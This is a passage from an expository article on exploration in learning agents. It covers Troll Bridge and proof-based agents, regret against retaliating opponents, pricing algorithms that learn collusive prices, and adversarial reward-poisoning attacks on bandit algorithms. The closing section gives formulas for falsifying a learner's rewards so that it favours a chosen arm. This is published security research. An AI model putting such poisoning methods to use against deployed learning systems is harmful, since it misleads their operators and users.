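The pessimist could escape by crossing on purpose in a small fraction of rounds. If that fraction were d, its average payoff from crossing would be d/(d + 0.005), which exceeds 0.5 once d is above 0.005. But it has no reason to cross on purpose while it rates crossing below staying, and any rule that made it do so would be an exploration rule.

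A designer can guard against this troll by making the agent start out confident. If the starting estimate for crossing is 1 and counts as ten observations, the agent will keep crossing after a few early collapses. On a bridge that always falls, it would cross about eleven times before giving up, losing about 5.5 in total. Under the troll, it earns about 0.5 more than the pessimist in every round. The small possible loss is worth accepting, provided that the agent can survive eleven collapses.

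### Trolls for other kinds of exploration

Epsilon-exploration is an easy target because a separate part of the program does the exploring. *Musings on Exploration* argues that the troll can be adapted to almost any exploration method that bandit researchers have devised.

Some learners add a bonus to the estimated value of actions they have rarely tried. Suppose an agent values crossing at 0.3 and staying at 0.5. It adds a bonus of 0.4 to crossing and almost none to staying, so it crosses. The adapted troll destroys the bridge whenever the agent would have stayed without the bonus. Each attempt lowers the agent's estimate and shrinks the bonus, so the agent crosses less often over time. A confident starting estimate has much the same effect as a bonus, and a troll that treated it as a bonus would defeat the insurance described above.

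Other learners add an action's expected immediate reward to the expected future value of the information it provides. Suppose an agent has 100 rounds left and thinks there is a 30% chance that the bridge always holds and a 70% chance that it always falls. Crossing once has an expected reward of 0.3, which is 0.2 less than the 0.5 from not crossing. If the bridge holds, the agent can gain an extra 0.5 in each of the other 99 rounds, so the information is worth 0.3 × 0.5 × 99 = 14.85, and the agent tries the bridge. If a troll destroys the bridge whenever a crossing has a high information value, the agent concludes that the bridge always falls and never tries it again.

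This troll can also stop agents that expect the bridge to hold. An agent that gives the bridge a 60% chance of holding would cross for the immediate payoff alone, but the information it would gain is still worth 0.4 × 0.5 × 99 = 19.8. If the troll reacts to any information value above 1, the agent gets across only if it is already about 98% sure the bridge is safe.

*Musings on Exploration* makes an exception for Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and takes the best action under that hypothesis. An agent with the 30% belief would cross 30% of the time. One commenter objects that this is still randomizing, so a troll can punish it. The post's author replies that the troll needs to distinguish between two separate causes of crossing, and that Thompson sampling uses a single rule throughout. The author then concedes that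 a troll could destroy the bridge whenever crossing is not the agent's highest-ranked action, which seems enough to settle the dispute. With the 30% belief, crossing ranks below staying on average, so the agent's first crossing brings down the bridge. With a 60% belief, the agent crosses safely and learns that it can.

People would probably do no better, according to the post. If a troll reacted to the thought of doing something unusual just to see what happens, a person who did not know this might also learn to stay away.

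### An agent that proves the bridge will fall

All these learners could have crossed with the right starting beliefs. Troll Bridge began as a problem for agents that reason about their own programs, and some of those agents refuse to cross whatever their starting beliefs. Demski's post *Troll Bridge* (2019) credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. In its main version, crossing safely is worth 10, staying is worth 0 and a collapse is worth −10. The agent tries to prove what each action would bring, using Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. It then takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. The troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", which for this agent means that its axioms are inconsistent and so prove every statement, true or false.

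Let L be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that L has a proof and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. According to its program, it must also have found a proof that crossing brings something better.
3. Both proofs cannot be right about an agent that crosses. With a little more work, it follows that the axioms are inconsistent, so the troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets −10.
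4. So if L is provable, L is true. By Löb's theorem, L is therefore provable.

The agent finds the proof and stays where it is.

The agent's certainty that the bridge would have fallen looks wrong to Demski, who does not object to the refusal itself. The bridge is safe only if the axioms are consistent, and a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that acts only on proofs has to refuse. Eisenstat's earlier account, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, traces this certainty to causally backwards reasoning. The agent's search for proofs causes its action, but the argument starts from the action and infers what the search must have found. It therefore shows what crossing would reveal about the agent, but the agent needs to know what crossing would cause.

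An agent that weighs probabilities makes a worse mistake. Demski gives it a "chicken rule", a version of Garrabrant's exploration rule that makes it take any action to which it assigns probability 0. The troll destroys the bridge if this rule makes the agent cross. By an argument like the one above, the agent becomes certain that the bridge would fall if it crossed, even if it is almost certain that its axioms are consistent. It would give up 10 points to avoid a collapse even if it lost only a millionth of a point when the bridge fell.

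Epsilon-exploration leads to the same result. Suppose the agent has a proof that crossing fails in this round but crosses anyway. Since it can also prove that staying is better, only exploration or the chicken rule could have made it cross, so the troll destroys the bridge. A proof that crossing fails therefore guarantees that it fails, and Löb's theorem again implies that such a proof exists. According to Demski, an exploring agent that uses a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, then find this proof and stop crossing.

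Choosing a policy with an earlier, weaker market only postpones this, because the early market also grows, however slowly, and eventually finds the proof. Demski pointed out this limitation when proposing the method.

### Whether a good agent should cross

*Musings on Exploration* considers Troll Bridge an unfair test. To learn what an action causes, an agent needs something like a randomized trial, in which it takes the action for reasons unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. The troll attacks this ability. The post argues that if an agent needs an assumption to perform well, it should not be expected to perform well on a problem that violates that assumption. The post criticizes forced exploration for other reasons, mainly that it eventually makes an agent do something irreversible, such as flying downwards near the ground, but does not see Troll Bridge as an argument against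 it.

Demski largely agrees about ordinary learners. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) sets two tests for a genuine Troll Bridge: crossing must be impossible whatever the agent initially believes, and it must still seem that the agent could simply cross and be fine. The version in which the troll punishes epsilon-exploration fails the first test, because an agent that starts out optimistic gets across. A harsher troll could destroy the bridge unless the agent already had a record of safe crossings, but then no agent could ever start such a record, and the problem would fail the second test. A learner that avoided that bridge would be no more foolish than someone who stopped touching a fire after being burned every time.

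Demski thinks that agents that reason with proofs do pass both tests. They have a complete and correct description of the troll, so they don't need to try crossing to learn that deliberate crossings are safe, yet they still refuse to cross. This limits the argument from *Musings on Exploration*, which excuses an agent that can learn about the bridge only by exploring. An agent that already knows the troll's rule has lost no information it needed.

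Some commenters on *Troll Bridge* defend the refusal anyway. One paraphrases the agent as reasoning that if it crossed, it must have proved that crossing was a good idea, and so proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski compares this to a chess player who sees that giving up the queen forces checkmate in four moves, but rejects the move because only weak players give up their queens and a weak player would bungle the rest. After some argument, Demski concedes that a bad-looking move can be evidence of worse moves to come. The reasoning still seems wrong to Demski when it is circular, so that the move looks bad only because the player expects to blunder after it, and the player expects to blunder only because the move looks bad. The agent that weighs probabilities is in this position, since it could have crossed as a calculated risk.

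Supporters of proof-based agents have also told Demski that the reasoning is sound, so the troll is unfair to punish it. Demski considers this the main point of disagreement, meaning that whether Troll Bridge counts against such agents depends almost entirely on whether it is unreasonable for them to think that their own action settles whether arithmetic is consistent.

### What counts as a fair problem

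Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, call a decision problem fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor ignores how or why someone one-boxes. A problem in which a predictor scanned people's brains and punished those who followed causal decision theory would be unfair. Functional decision theory tells an agent to choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure everywhere, including inside any predictor that models it. They claim that it does at least as well as causal and evidential decision theory in every fair problem.

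They need some such restriction because they judge theories by results. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes their view, how rational a pattern of behaviour is depends on how good it is for the agent. Without a restriction, any theory could be made to fail this test. The forum discussion *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* includes the point that, for any decision theory, one can construct a world where everyone who rejects it is rewarded and everyone who follows it is murdered.

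A penalty for randomizing can be fair or unfair in this sense. Alexander and colleagues' test that rewards an agent for choosing the same action twice seems fair, since randomizing agents do worse on it only because of their actions. A predictor that penalizes certain odds is fair if an agent's odds count as part of its behaviour, and unfair if only the final action counts. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their predictor rewards anyone who one-boxes "predictably", which suggests that odds do count. The fairness of Nozick's rule would still be doubtful, because two people with the same odds can differ in whether they *consciously* randomized.

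The troll is unfair on both readings. The optimistic explorer crosses in 99.5% of rounds. An outside observer could not tell its choices from those of an agent that has no exploration rule and a fixed policy of crossing with probability 0.995. Yet the explorer averages 0.9925 and the other agent 0.9975, because the bridge falls only under the explorer.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they cannot yet state their criterion precisely. Suppose Fiona follows their theory, and a game punishes anyone who acts as a copy of Fiona would. The outcome depends only on what each player does, but Fiona always loses and other players may not. They suggest comparing Fiona's result with another agent's result in a version of the game that uses a copy of that agent instead, though they do not know how to adapt games this way in general.

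The adapted trolls come close to this kind of translation, since each learner faces a troll aimed at its own way of exploring. If nearly every learner can fail its own version, failure is weak evidence about which learner is best. Failure may still matter to a designer, because unfair environments can exist. Real trolls are not among Demski's main concerns, though, and Demski uses the problem mainly to check theories of what would happen if an agent acted differently.

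### Proposed ways across

One commenter on *Troll Bridge* suggests that the agent stop thinking before it reaches the proof. Demski answers that the proof is short, so an agent that stopped early enough to miss it would have the same poor beliefs as a very early market. The agent also couldn't find out whether avoiding a line of thought was a mistake.

*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) changes the logical inductor instead. In the standard version, a trader who buys a statement that already has a proof cannot lose money, so the market's borrowing limits do not restrain it, and it can buy enough shares to overwhelm every trader who disagrees. A proof that the bridge will fall therefore makes the agent believe it will. The agent then crosses only when exploring, and the bridge falls whenever it crosses. So if there is a proof that the bridge will fall, it does fall, which is the premise required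 to apply Löb's theorem.

The post breaks the link by capping the number of shares each trader can move at a time, even when a statement has a proof. It also adds a rich trader, the enforcer, which buys shares in a safe crossing whenever they cost less than 51 cents. As long as the enforcer has enough money, it keeps the expected payoff of crossing above 0.505, while the payoff of staying is 0.5. The agent would then keep crossing even if it found a proof of disaster, so the argument for disaster fails.

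The plan depends on the enforcer staying rich. Its opponents sell it shares for at most 51 cents, and each share pays a dollar if the agent crosses safely. With the 1% exploration rate used above, about 99.5% of crossings are safe, so the sellers lose about 48 cents a share on average. The post conjectures that gamblers with such bad odds will almost never catch up with a much richer opponent. This is very plausible. In a simplified game where bets settle at once and nobody can go into debt, a standard inequality implies that opponents who start with 1% of the money have at most a 2% chance of ever holding half of it.

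In the actual market, bets can take a long time to settle, so the post also assumes that news of safe crossings arrives at least as quickly as news of collapses. Otherwise the enforcer might run out of money while waiting for its winnings.

If these assumptions hold, the agent crosses, but only because its designer gave most of the money to an optimist. An equally rich pessimist could keep the price low. The agent would then cross only when exploring, and every collapse would earn the pessimist money. With the new market, the reasoning agent's success therefore depends on its starting beliefs, just as the simple learner's does. This is still better than an agent that is certain to stop crossing eventually.

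The post's author calls the solution "horribly hacky" and expects the right one not to use exploration steps. The capped market is not quite a logical inductor by definition, although the author argues that it keeps all the good properties proved in *Logical Induction*. Demski finds this sort of solution unprincipled. An agent that is slow to accept proofs leaves easy profits for traders who notice, and correcting this apparent flaw would make the agent go back to refusing to cross.

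*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* proposes an agent that fully accepts proofs but keeps two estimates for each action. The conditional expectation is the payoff it would expect if it learned that it will cross. The counterfactual expectation, which it uses to choose, is the payoff it thinks crossing would cause. Demski argues that the two must agree in practice, because otherwise a bookmaker could sell the agent a set of bets that is sure to lose. But they can differ within a hypothetical argument. Suppose the agent has a proof that crossing pays −10. Its conditional expectation falls to −10, but its counterfactual expectation, based on many safe crossings, can remain at 10. The agent may then cross because it expects to do well, which gives the troll no reason to act. The proof of disaster fails at this step, so both estimates stay at 10.

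A troll could respond by destroying the bridge whenever the two estimates differed. Demski replies that no agent could succeed against such a troll, because it would punish every agent that does not decide by conditional expectations, and agents that do decide that way never cross.

Demski had not constructed such an agent when the post appeared, and it would still have to learn its counterfactual expectations by crossing bridges. Demski would prefer not to force it to explore, since a forced explorer would eventually press even a button that destroys the world. The agent would instead try something new only when the information seemed valuable enough to justify it. But the information-value troll punishes exactly this behaviour, so an agent that began with doubts about the bridge could still never cross it.

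## Opponents that retaliate after an exploratory move

In a repeated game, an opponent can lower an agent's reward by responding to an exploratory move in later rounds, even if it sees only the agent's moves and, unlike the troll in Troll Bridge, can't tell why the agent made them. How much the agent loses depends on how long the opponent remembers the move and how the agent reacts to the response.

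### One exploratory defection in a hundred rounds

Suppose two players face a prisoner's dilemma in every round. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The opponent plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. (The imitator in Garrabrant's dilemma tried to forecast the agent's next move instead.)

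An agent that cooperates except for a 0.01 chance of an exploratory defection in each round loses little. The defection earns it 5 instead of 3, but the opponent defects in the next round, and the agent gets 0 instead of 3. Each exploration therefore lowers its total payoff by 1, and it averages about 2.99 a round.

The agent does much worse if it plays tit-for-tat too, with an exploration rule that flips its move with probability 0.01. It then answers the opponent's retaliation with a defection of its own, the opponent answers that one, and so on. Only the last pair of moves matters for what happens next:

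| Agent's and opponent's moves | Agent's payoff | Next moves without a flip | Next moves with a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | Cooperate, cooperate | Defect, cooperate |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | Defect, cooperate | Cooperate, cooperate |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | Cooperate, defect | Defect, defect |
| Defect, defect | 1 | Defect, defect | Cooperate, defect |

Each pair of moves appears exactly once in the third column and once in the fourth. If all four pairs have probability 1/4 in one round and the flip rate is e, each has probability (1 − e)/4 + e/4 = 1/4 in the next round. Flips can take the players from any pair to any other, and mutual cooperation can repeat, so the probabilities approach 1/4 from any starting point. The agent's long-run average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

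The flip rate cancels out, so the result holds for any rate strictly between 0 and 1. At a rate of 0.01, the players cooperate for about 100 rounds, until a flip makes them start taking turns defecting. The next flip, on average another 100 rounds later, leads to either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. At a rate of one in a million, each phase lasts about a million rounds, but the share of time spent in each is the same. Against a sampling predictor, an agent that explored less lost less per round. Here, exploring less only delays the loss, though that may be enough if the game is short.

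An opponent playing grim trigger cooperates until the agent first defects, then defects forever. The agent's first exploratory defection comes after 100 rounds on average. That defection earns the agent 5, but afterward it can earn at most 1 a round. Even if it then makes its best reply, which is to keep defecting, it can expect only about 10,200 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 30,000 if it had never explored. An agent whose exploration rate shrinks as 1/t will still eventually explore and trigger the same punishment.

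Learning can lower the agent's score further. When the mostly cooperating agent faces tit-for-tat, its defections score 4.96 on average and its cooperative moves 2.97. A learner that kept one average for each action would switch to defecting and soon score 1 a round.

### Counting the opponent's response

Learning theorists usually judge a learner by its regret, which is how much less reward it earned than the best fixed action would have earned against the same moves by the opponent. This measure ranks players in the wrong order against tit-for-tat. Over 1,000 rounds, a player that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, a total of 1,004. Its regret is zero, because the opponent defected in 999 of those rounds and cooperating against the same moves would have earned less. A player that always cooperates earns 3,000, but its regret is 2,000, because the opponent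 cooperated throughout and defecting against those moves would have earned 5,000.

*How to Combine Expert (and Novice) Advice When Actions Impact the Environment?* (de Farias and Megiddo, 2003) reports that earlier regret-minimizing algorithms converged to mutual defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The paper's algorithm, which accounts for the long-term effect of its actions on the opponent, could induce cooperation.

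Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose a different measure, policy regret, which also counts how the opponent would have responded if the learner had played the fixed action throughout. They write the loss in round t as fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ), a number between 0 and 1 that may depend on every move the learner has made. If X₁, …, X_T are the learner's actual moves over T rounds, the two measures are the largest values, over all fixed actions y, of

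regret = expected sum of fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y)

policy regret = expected sum of fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − fₜ(y, …, y).

Ordinary regret compares the learner's loss with the loss it would have had by playing y while the opponent kept reacting to the original moves. Policy regret uses the loss it would have had if it had played y throughout and the opponent had reacted to those moves. In the example above, using payoffs instead of losses, the constant defector has a policy regret of 3,000 − 1,004 = 1,996 and the constant cooperator has none.

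Arora and colleagues also point out that a learner can keep its ordinary regret low by cheating. Suppose the opponent always follows a certain action by imposing the maximum loss in the next round, whatever the learner does in that round. A learner that kept repeating this action would do terribly, but its regret would stay low because every alternative would look just as bad.

### What a learner can guarantee

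Arora and colleagues prove that for any learner, some opponent with unlimited memory makes the learner's policy regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. In their proof, y is an action that the learner takes in round 1 with some probability p above zero. The opponent imposes no loss in that round. If the learner took y, the opponent imposes a loss of 1 in every later round. Otherwise it never imposes any. The learner's expected loss is p(T − 1), while playing any other action in every round would have given no loss. The learner's ordinary regret is zero, because after round 1 all actions give the same loss.

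A deterministic learner is no safer from this opponent, because it takes its first action with probability 1. The theorem therefore concerns irreversible penalties in general, and exploration is one way to incur them.

Another of their opponents targets EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm that chooses each arm with some probability and updates these probabilities from its losses. The opponent repeats EXP3's calculations and sets each arm's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 currently gives it, which makes the opponent a distribution-reading predictor. It reports the losses truthfully, unlike an adversary that alters the learner's data. EXP3's probabilities become equal, so with two arms it loses about half a point per round. A player that stuck to one arm would lose less and less, because the simulated EXP3 would respond to the losses by lowering that arm's probability.

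If the opponent remembers only the learner's last m moves, it helps for the learner to play each chosen action for a block of τ rounds and then give its original algorithm the average loss from the block. Only the first m rounds of a block can reflect earlier choices. After those rounds, the opponent responds exactly as it would if the learner had always played that action.

Tit-for-tat responds only to the learner's previous move. With blocks of 100 rounds, a block of defection after a block of cooperation yields 5 once and 1 in the other 99 rounds, an average of 1.04. A block of cooperation after a block of defection yields 0 once and 3 in the other 99 rounds, an average of 2.97. The learner's estimates now favor cooperation, although they favored defection when it explored one round at a time.

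If the original algorithm has regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, Arora and colleagues prove that with blocks longer than m the new one has policy regret of at most

τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term is the original regret over T/τ blocks, multiplied by the block length. The second counts the m rounds in each block that earlier choices may affect, and the third covers an unfinished last block. For a bandit algorithm, R(J) is roughly √J, so the first term is about √(Tτ). Longer blocks increase this term and reduce the second. The two balance when τ is about T^(1/3), which the learner can set without knowing m, and policy regret then grows as T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, blocks are about 100 rounds long and policy regret is on the order of 10,000, or 0.01 per round.

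### Why it cannot do much better

Arora and colleagues left open whether a better learner could improve on T^(2/3). *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) showed that in general none can, even if the opponent reacts only by adding 1 to the loss each time the learner changes its action. Such an opponent needs to remember only the learner's previous move, and it penalizes exploration directly because the learner cannot try another action without switching.

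In their proof, the losses of two arms follow the same random walk, with steps of typical size 1, except that one arm is always better by T^(−1/3). A learner that stays on one arm sees only the walk, which doesn't reveal whether the other arm is better. Each switch lets it compare the arms, but the walk's random step adds noise to the comparison. Over a million rounds, the difference between the arms is 0.01, so the learner needs about 10,000 switches to detect it reliably, which adds about 10,000 to its loss. If it switches much less often, it cannot tell which arm is better, and losing an extra 0.01 a round on the wrong arm also adds up to 10,000.

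The walk can drift far outside the usual range of losses. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, removed this weakness by proving nearly the same bound for losses between 0 and 1. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also covered learners that see what every action would have cost in the current round. Apart from logarithmic factors, the lowest guaranteed policy regret grows as follows:

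| Opponent | Learner sees the loss of every action | Learner sees only its own loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores past moves | √T | √T |
| Charges for switching | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Remembers a fixed number of moves, at least two | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Remembers everything | T | T |

*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) has since settled the regret rate for switching costs up to a constant factor. With a fixed number of arms, the rate is T^(2/3) divided by (log T)^(2/3), so playing one arm throughout each block is slightly suboptimal. Gan's learner switches at random times within blocks and gives more weight to the losses just before and after a switch, because any drift common to both arms has little time to build up between them.

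These are worst-case results, and a learner that knew it was facing tit-for-tat could cooperate. They also show that the important distinction is whether an opponent's memory is bounded. De Farias and Megiddo's analysis, as Arora and colleagues describe it, assumes that the learner can learn an action's value at any point by repeating it long enough. This is true of tit-for-tat but false of grim trigger, where no amount of cooperation after the first defection reveals what cooperation was worth before it.

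More recent work looks for conditions that suit strategic opponents better. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) considers opponents that respond to the learner's last m policies, so they can react to the learner's move probabilities as well as its moves. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) requires players to behave similarly after similar histories, which presumably excludes an opponent that permanently changes its behaviour because of one old defection.

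### Forgiving opponents

Opponents also have a reason to forgive, because retaliating against random moves hurts both sides. Kraines and Kraines (1993), in *Learning to cooperate with Pavlov*, note that tit-for-tat does poorly against its clone when moves sometimes go wrong. Generous tit-for-tat cooperates after some of the other player's defections. If the opponent forgives one defection in ten, the tit-for-tat agent with a flip rate of 0.01 averages about 2.93 instead of 2.25, and the opponent's average rises from 2.25 to 2.89.

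An opponent that forgives too often can be exploited. If it forgives a defection with probability g, an agent that defects once and then cooperates gains 2 immediately and loses 3(1 − g) on average in the next round, so deliberate defection is profitable when g exceeds 1/3.

The exploring player can also end the feud by accepting retaliation for its own mistake without defecting in return. This strategy, contrite tit-for-tat, loses only 1 point per exploration against ordinary tit-for-tat. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* found in tournaments and simulations that generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise, and that contrite tit-for-tat did even better against players that had.

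A third strategy, Pavlov or win-stay lose-shift, repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after 1 or 0. If two Pavlov players are cooperating and one defects by accident, it gets 5 and defects again, while the other gets 0 and switches to defection. Both now get 1, so both switch back to cooperation. Over these two rounds, the player that defected by accident gets 6, the same as if both had kept cooperating, while the other gets 1 instead of 6.

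An agent that always cooperates except when exploring does much worse against Pavlov than against tit-for-tat, averaging about 1.5 instead of 2.99. After the agent's first exploratory defection, Pavlov switches to defection. It gets 5 in the next round, when the agent cooperates again, so it keeps defecting until the agent makes another exploratory defection. Pavlov therefore exploits the agent half the time. The agent could avoid most of this loss by defecting once more right after each exploratory defection.

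### Price cuts among pricing algorithms

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had Q-learning programs set prices for competing firms, so both players were learners. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Calvano and colleagues attributed this to strategies that punish a price cut for a while and then gradually return to high prices.

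Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of learners. Each firm chose among 15 prices, knowing both firms' previous prices, and explored less and less over two million steps. The researchers then switched off learning and exploration and forced one firm to undercut the other for a single period. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006, after 4.7 periods on average. Undercutting raised the firm's profit by 0.035 at first but lowered it by 0.208 afterwards, and it was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. A single exploratory price cut therefore usually reduces a firm's profit against these learners, much as a single defection lowers a player's score against tit-for-tat.

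But the rival's response may not be punishment in the usual sense. When the researchers forced a firm to raise its price, which benefits the rival, the rival still cut its price in 960 pairs. In 914 pairs, every combination of prices eventually led back to the same pattern, so prices would have returned to it after any disturbance. When the learners faced a programmed grim-trigger rival that started by cooperating, 77% undercut it within four periods and set off permanent retaliation.

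The retaliation also fails to deter a better-planned deviation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated each firm's best strategy against its partner's fixed one, and found that it would raise profits by 17.5% on average. In five pairs trained until their behaviour was stable, as in the original study, the gain was still 10.4%. The learners had missed these gains because they stopped exploring too early.

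Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, had already defended the original interpretation. They note that grim trigger also punishes price increases, although they find it puzzling that trial and error should teach this. Learners with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish anything, settled on prices close to cost when they explored at random, but on high prices when they explored only because their starting estimates were too high. Learners that explored at random and remembered the last period settled on high prices only if they gave enough weight to future profits, as one would expect if punishment mattered. This is good evidence that the threat of a price war plays some part in keeping prices high, but the 2026 results show that it deters only simple price cuts.

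### Learners that never stop exploring

In those experiments exploration fades away, so an exploratory price cut happens only when the researchers force one. If the learners keep exploring, their random moves can repeatedly end cooperation, even if neither learner retaliates. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) studies Q-learners with a constant exploration rate and no memory of past prices. While both charge high prices, the value they estimate for high prices rises. Then one explores a low price, finds it profitable, and keeps it. The other soon does the same, and low prices become less and less profitable until both learners return to high prices at about the same time.

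This recovery depends on the learners updating at the same time. When Conjeaud and colleagues let two such learners update together for 100,000 rounds and then made them update at separate times, the learners no longer returned to high prices together and ended up charging low prices most of the time. Raising the exploration rate at first reduced collusion in their simulations, but at high rates average prices rose again simply because random prices are often high. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, a 2024 paper on learners of this type, proves that as the exploration rate approaches zero, so does the long-run probability of collusion. It attributes the collusion in simulations to insufficient learning time.

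Learners that remember the last round can keep cooperating for longer. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, simulated pairs of these learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with exploration rates fixed between 0.1 and 0.2. They tried 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with ten runs of 200 million rounds for each. Three strategies can form an equilibrium when both players use the same one: always defecting, grim trigger and Pavlov. Grim trigger almost never appeared in the results. Where cooperation lasted, Pavlov was one of the main strategies behind it, probably because it recovers from an exploratory defection within two rounds.

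Whether cooperation dominates depends on the payoffs, the exploration rate and the discount factor, a number below 1 that measures how much the learners value future rewards. Meylahn and Schäfer derive an approximate discount factor above which cooperation should dominate, by comparing how easily random fluctuations move learners away from Pavlov and from constant defection. With the payoffs used above, 5, 3, 1 and 0, this threshold is at least 1.5, so defection should dominate however little the learners explore. If the payoff for mutual cooperation were 4 instead of 3, the threshold would be about 0.67 with almost no exploration and 0.85 at an exploration rate of 0.1. At a rate of 0.2 it would exceed 1, so defection should dominate however much the learners value future rewards. In the simulations, the formula was very good for predicting when mutual defection would take up most of the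 rounds, but much less reliable for mutual cooperation.

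## Adversaries that tamper with exploration rounds

Opponents in a repeated game change the rewards a learner earns. An adversary can instead falsify only the learner's record of those rewards, as a seller does by posting fake reviews. Targeting exploration rounds requires the least falsification, because there are few of them and they supply nearly all of what the learner knows about the actions it rarely takes.

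In the two-armed bandit, arm A pays a dollar with probability 0.5 and arm B with probability 0.6, and the learner explores with probability 1/t in round t. An adversary wants the learner to pull A, so whenever B pays a dollar, it makes the learner record a zero. The learner's estimate for B stays at 0, so once A has paid, the learner pulls A whenever it is not exploring. In a million rounds it explores about 14 times, and about half of those pulls go to B. The adversary falsifies about five dollars' worth of rewards, and the learner earns about 100,000 dollars less than it would by pulling B.

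### How the attack works

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) began the study of such attacks. In each round, the adversary sees which arm the learner pulled and the reward it produced, and can subtract any amount from that reward before the learner sees it. The attack succeeds if the learner pulls a chosen target arm in all but a vanishing share of rounds, while the total size of the adversary's changes grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

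Raising the target arm's rewards would defeat this purpose. In the example, the adversary would have to add more than ten cents to A's reward in nearly every round, and over a million rounds these additions would total as much as the damage they cause. Lowering the other arms' rewards requires much less tampering because the learner rarely pulls those arms.

An adversary that knew every arm's true mean could subtract slightly more than the gap between each better arm and the target. Without that knowledge, it could try subtracting a fixed amount, but this fails if the amount is smaller than the largest gap and wastes effort if it is much larger. Jun and colleagues' adversary works from the observed averages instead. After each pull of another arm, it subtracts just enough to ensure that

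recorded average of that arm ≤ recorded average of the target − 2β(n),

where n is the number of times the learner has pulled the target. The margin β(n) allows for sampling error:

β(n) = √[(2σ²/n) × ln(π²Kn²/3δ)].

Here σ measures the noise in the rewards, K is the number of arms and δ is the risk of failure that the adversary accepts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of an arm's true rewards after n pulls always stays within β(n) of the arm's mean. The target's average can therefore fall by at most 2β(n) later, while the other arm's average doesn't change until the learner pulls that arm again. The target stays ahead whenever the learner follows its estimates, so the learner pulls the other arm again only in an exploration round. The adversary then restores the margin.

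The total reward the adversary subtracts depends on how often the learner explores. If the exploration rate falls as 1/t, the learner explores each of the other arms a number of times proportional to log T in T rounds. Over many pulls, the adversary subtracts little more than the true gap per pull, so the total also grows as log T. At a constant exploration rate, the total would grow in proportion to T.

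Jun and colleagues simulated a learner choosing between two arms whose means differed by 0.1, with noise of 0.1 and an exploration rate of 1/t. In 10,000 rounds, the learner pulled the worse arm 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without it. The attack made the learner prefer the worse arm without changing how much it explored. In both cases, it pulled the arm it thought worse about 6 times, roughly what one initial pull and its exploration rate would produce.

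### Learners that decide when to explore

UCB, short for upper confidence bound, is a standard bandit algorithm that explores without randomizing. In round t it pulls the arm with the highest value of

average + 3σ√(ln t / n),

where n is the number of times it has pulled that arm. The second term is a bonus for arms it has neglected. It grows slowly over time, so UCB eventually returns to every arm.

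Jun and colleagues attacked UCB in much the same way, in 100 trials of 10 million rounds. The learner pulled the worse arm in all but 2 rounds. Without the attack, it pulled that arm 156 times. The attack doesn't change the reward from the first pull of each arm, so a single false reward was apparently enough.

This is possible because the worse an arm looks, the longer UCB waits for the arm's bonus to grow large enough before it pulls the arm again. Suppose that the noise is 0.1 and that after two pulls the adversary has lowered an arm's average to 1 below the target's. UCB will not pull that arm again until its bonus reaches about 1, which requires ln t to be about 22, or some 4.5 billion rounds. An adversary cannot postpone forced exploration in this way.

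*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2020) describes an attack on this weakness that requires less total change to the rewards. The adversary widens the gap exponentially with each pull, so UCB pulls each of the other arms only about log log T times. The total change grows roughly as √(log T), a rate that Jun and colleagues had reached only for an adversary that knows the number of rounds in advance. In a simulation of a million rounds with noise of 0.1 and a gap of 1, Zuo's attack changed the rewards by a total of 2.4, compared with 129.4 for Jun and colleagues' attack.

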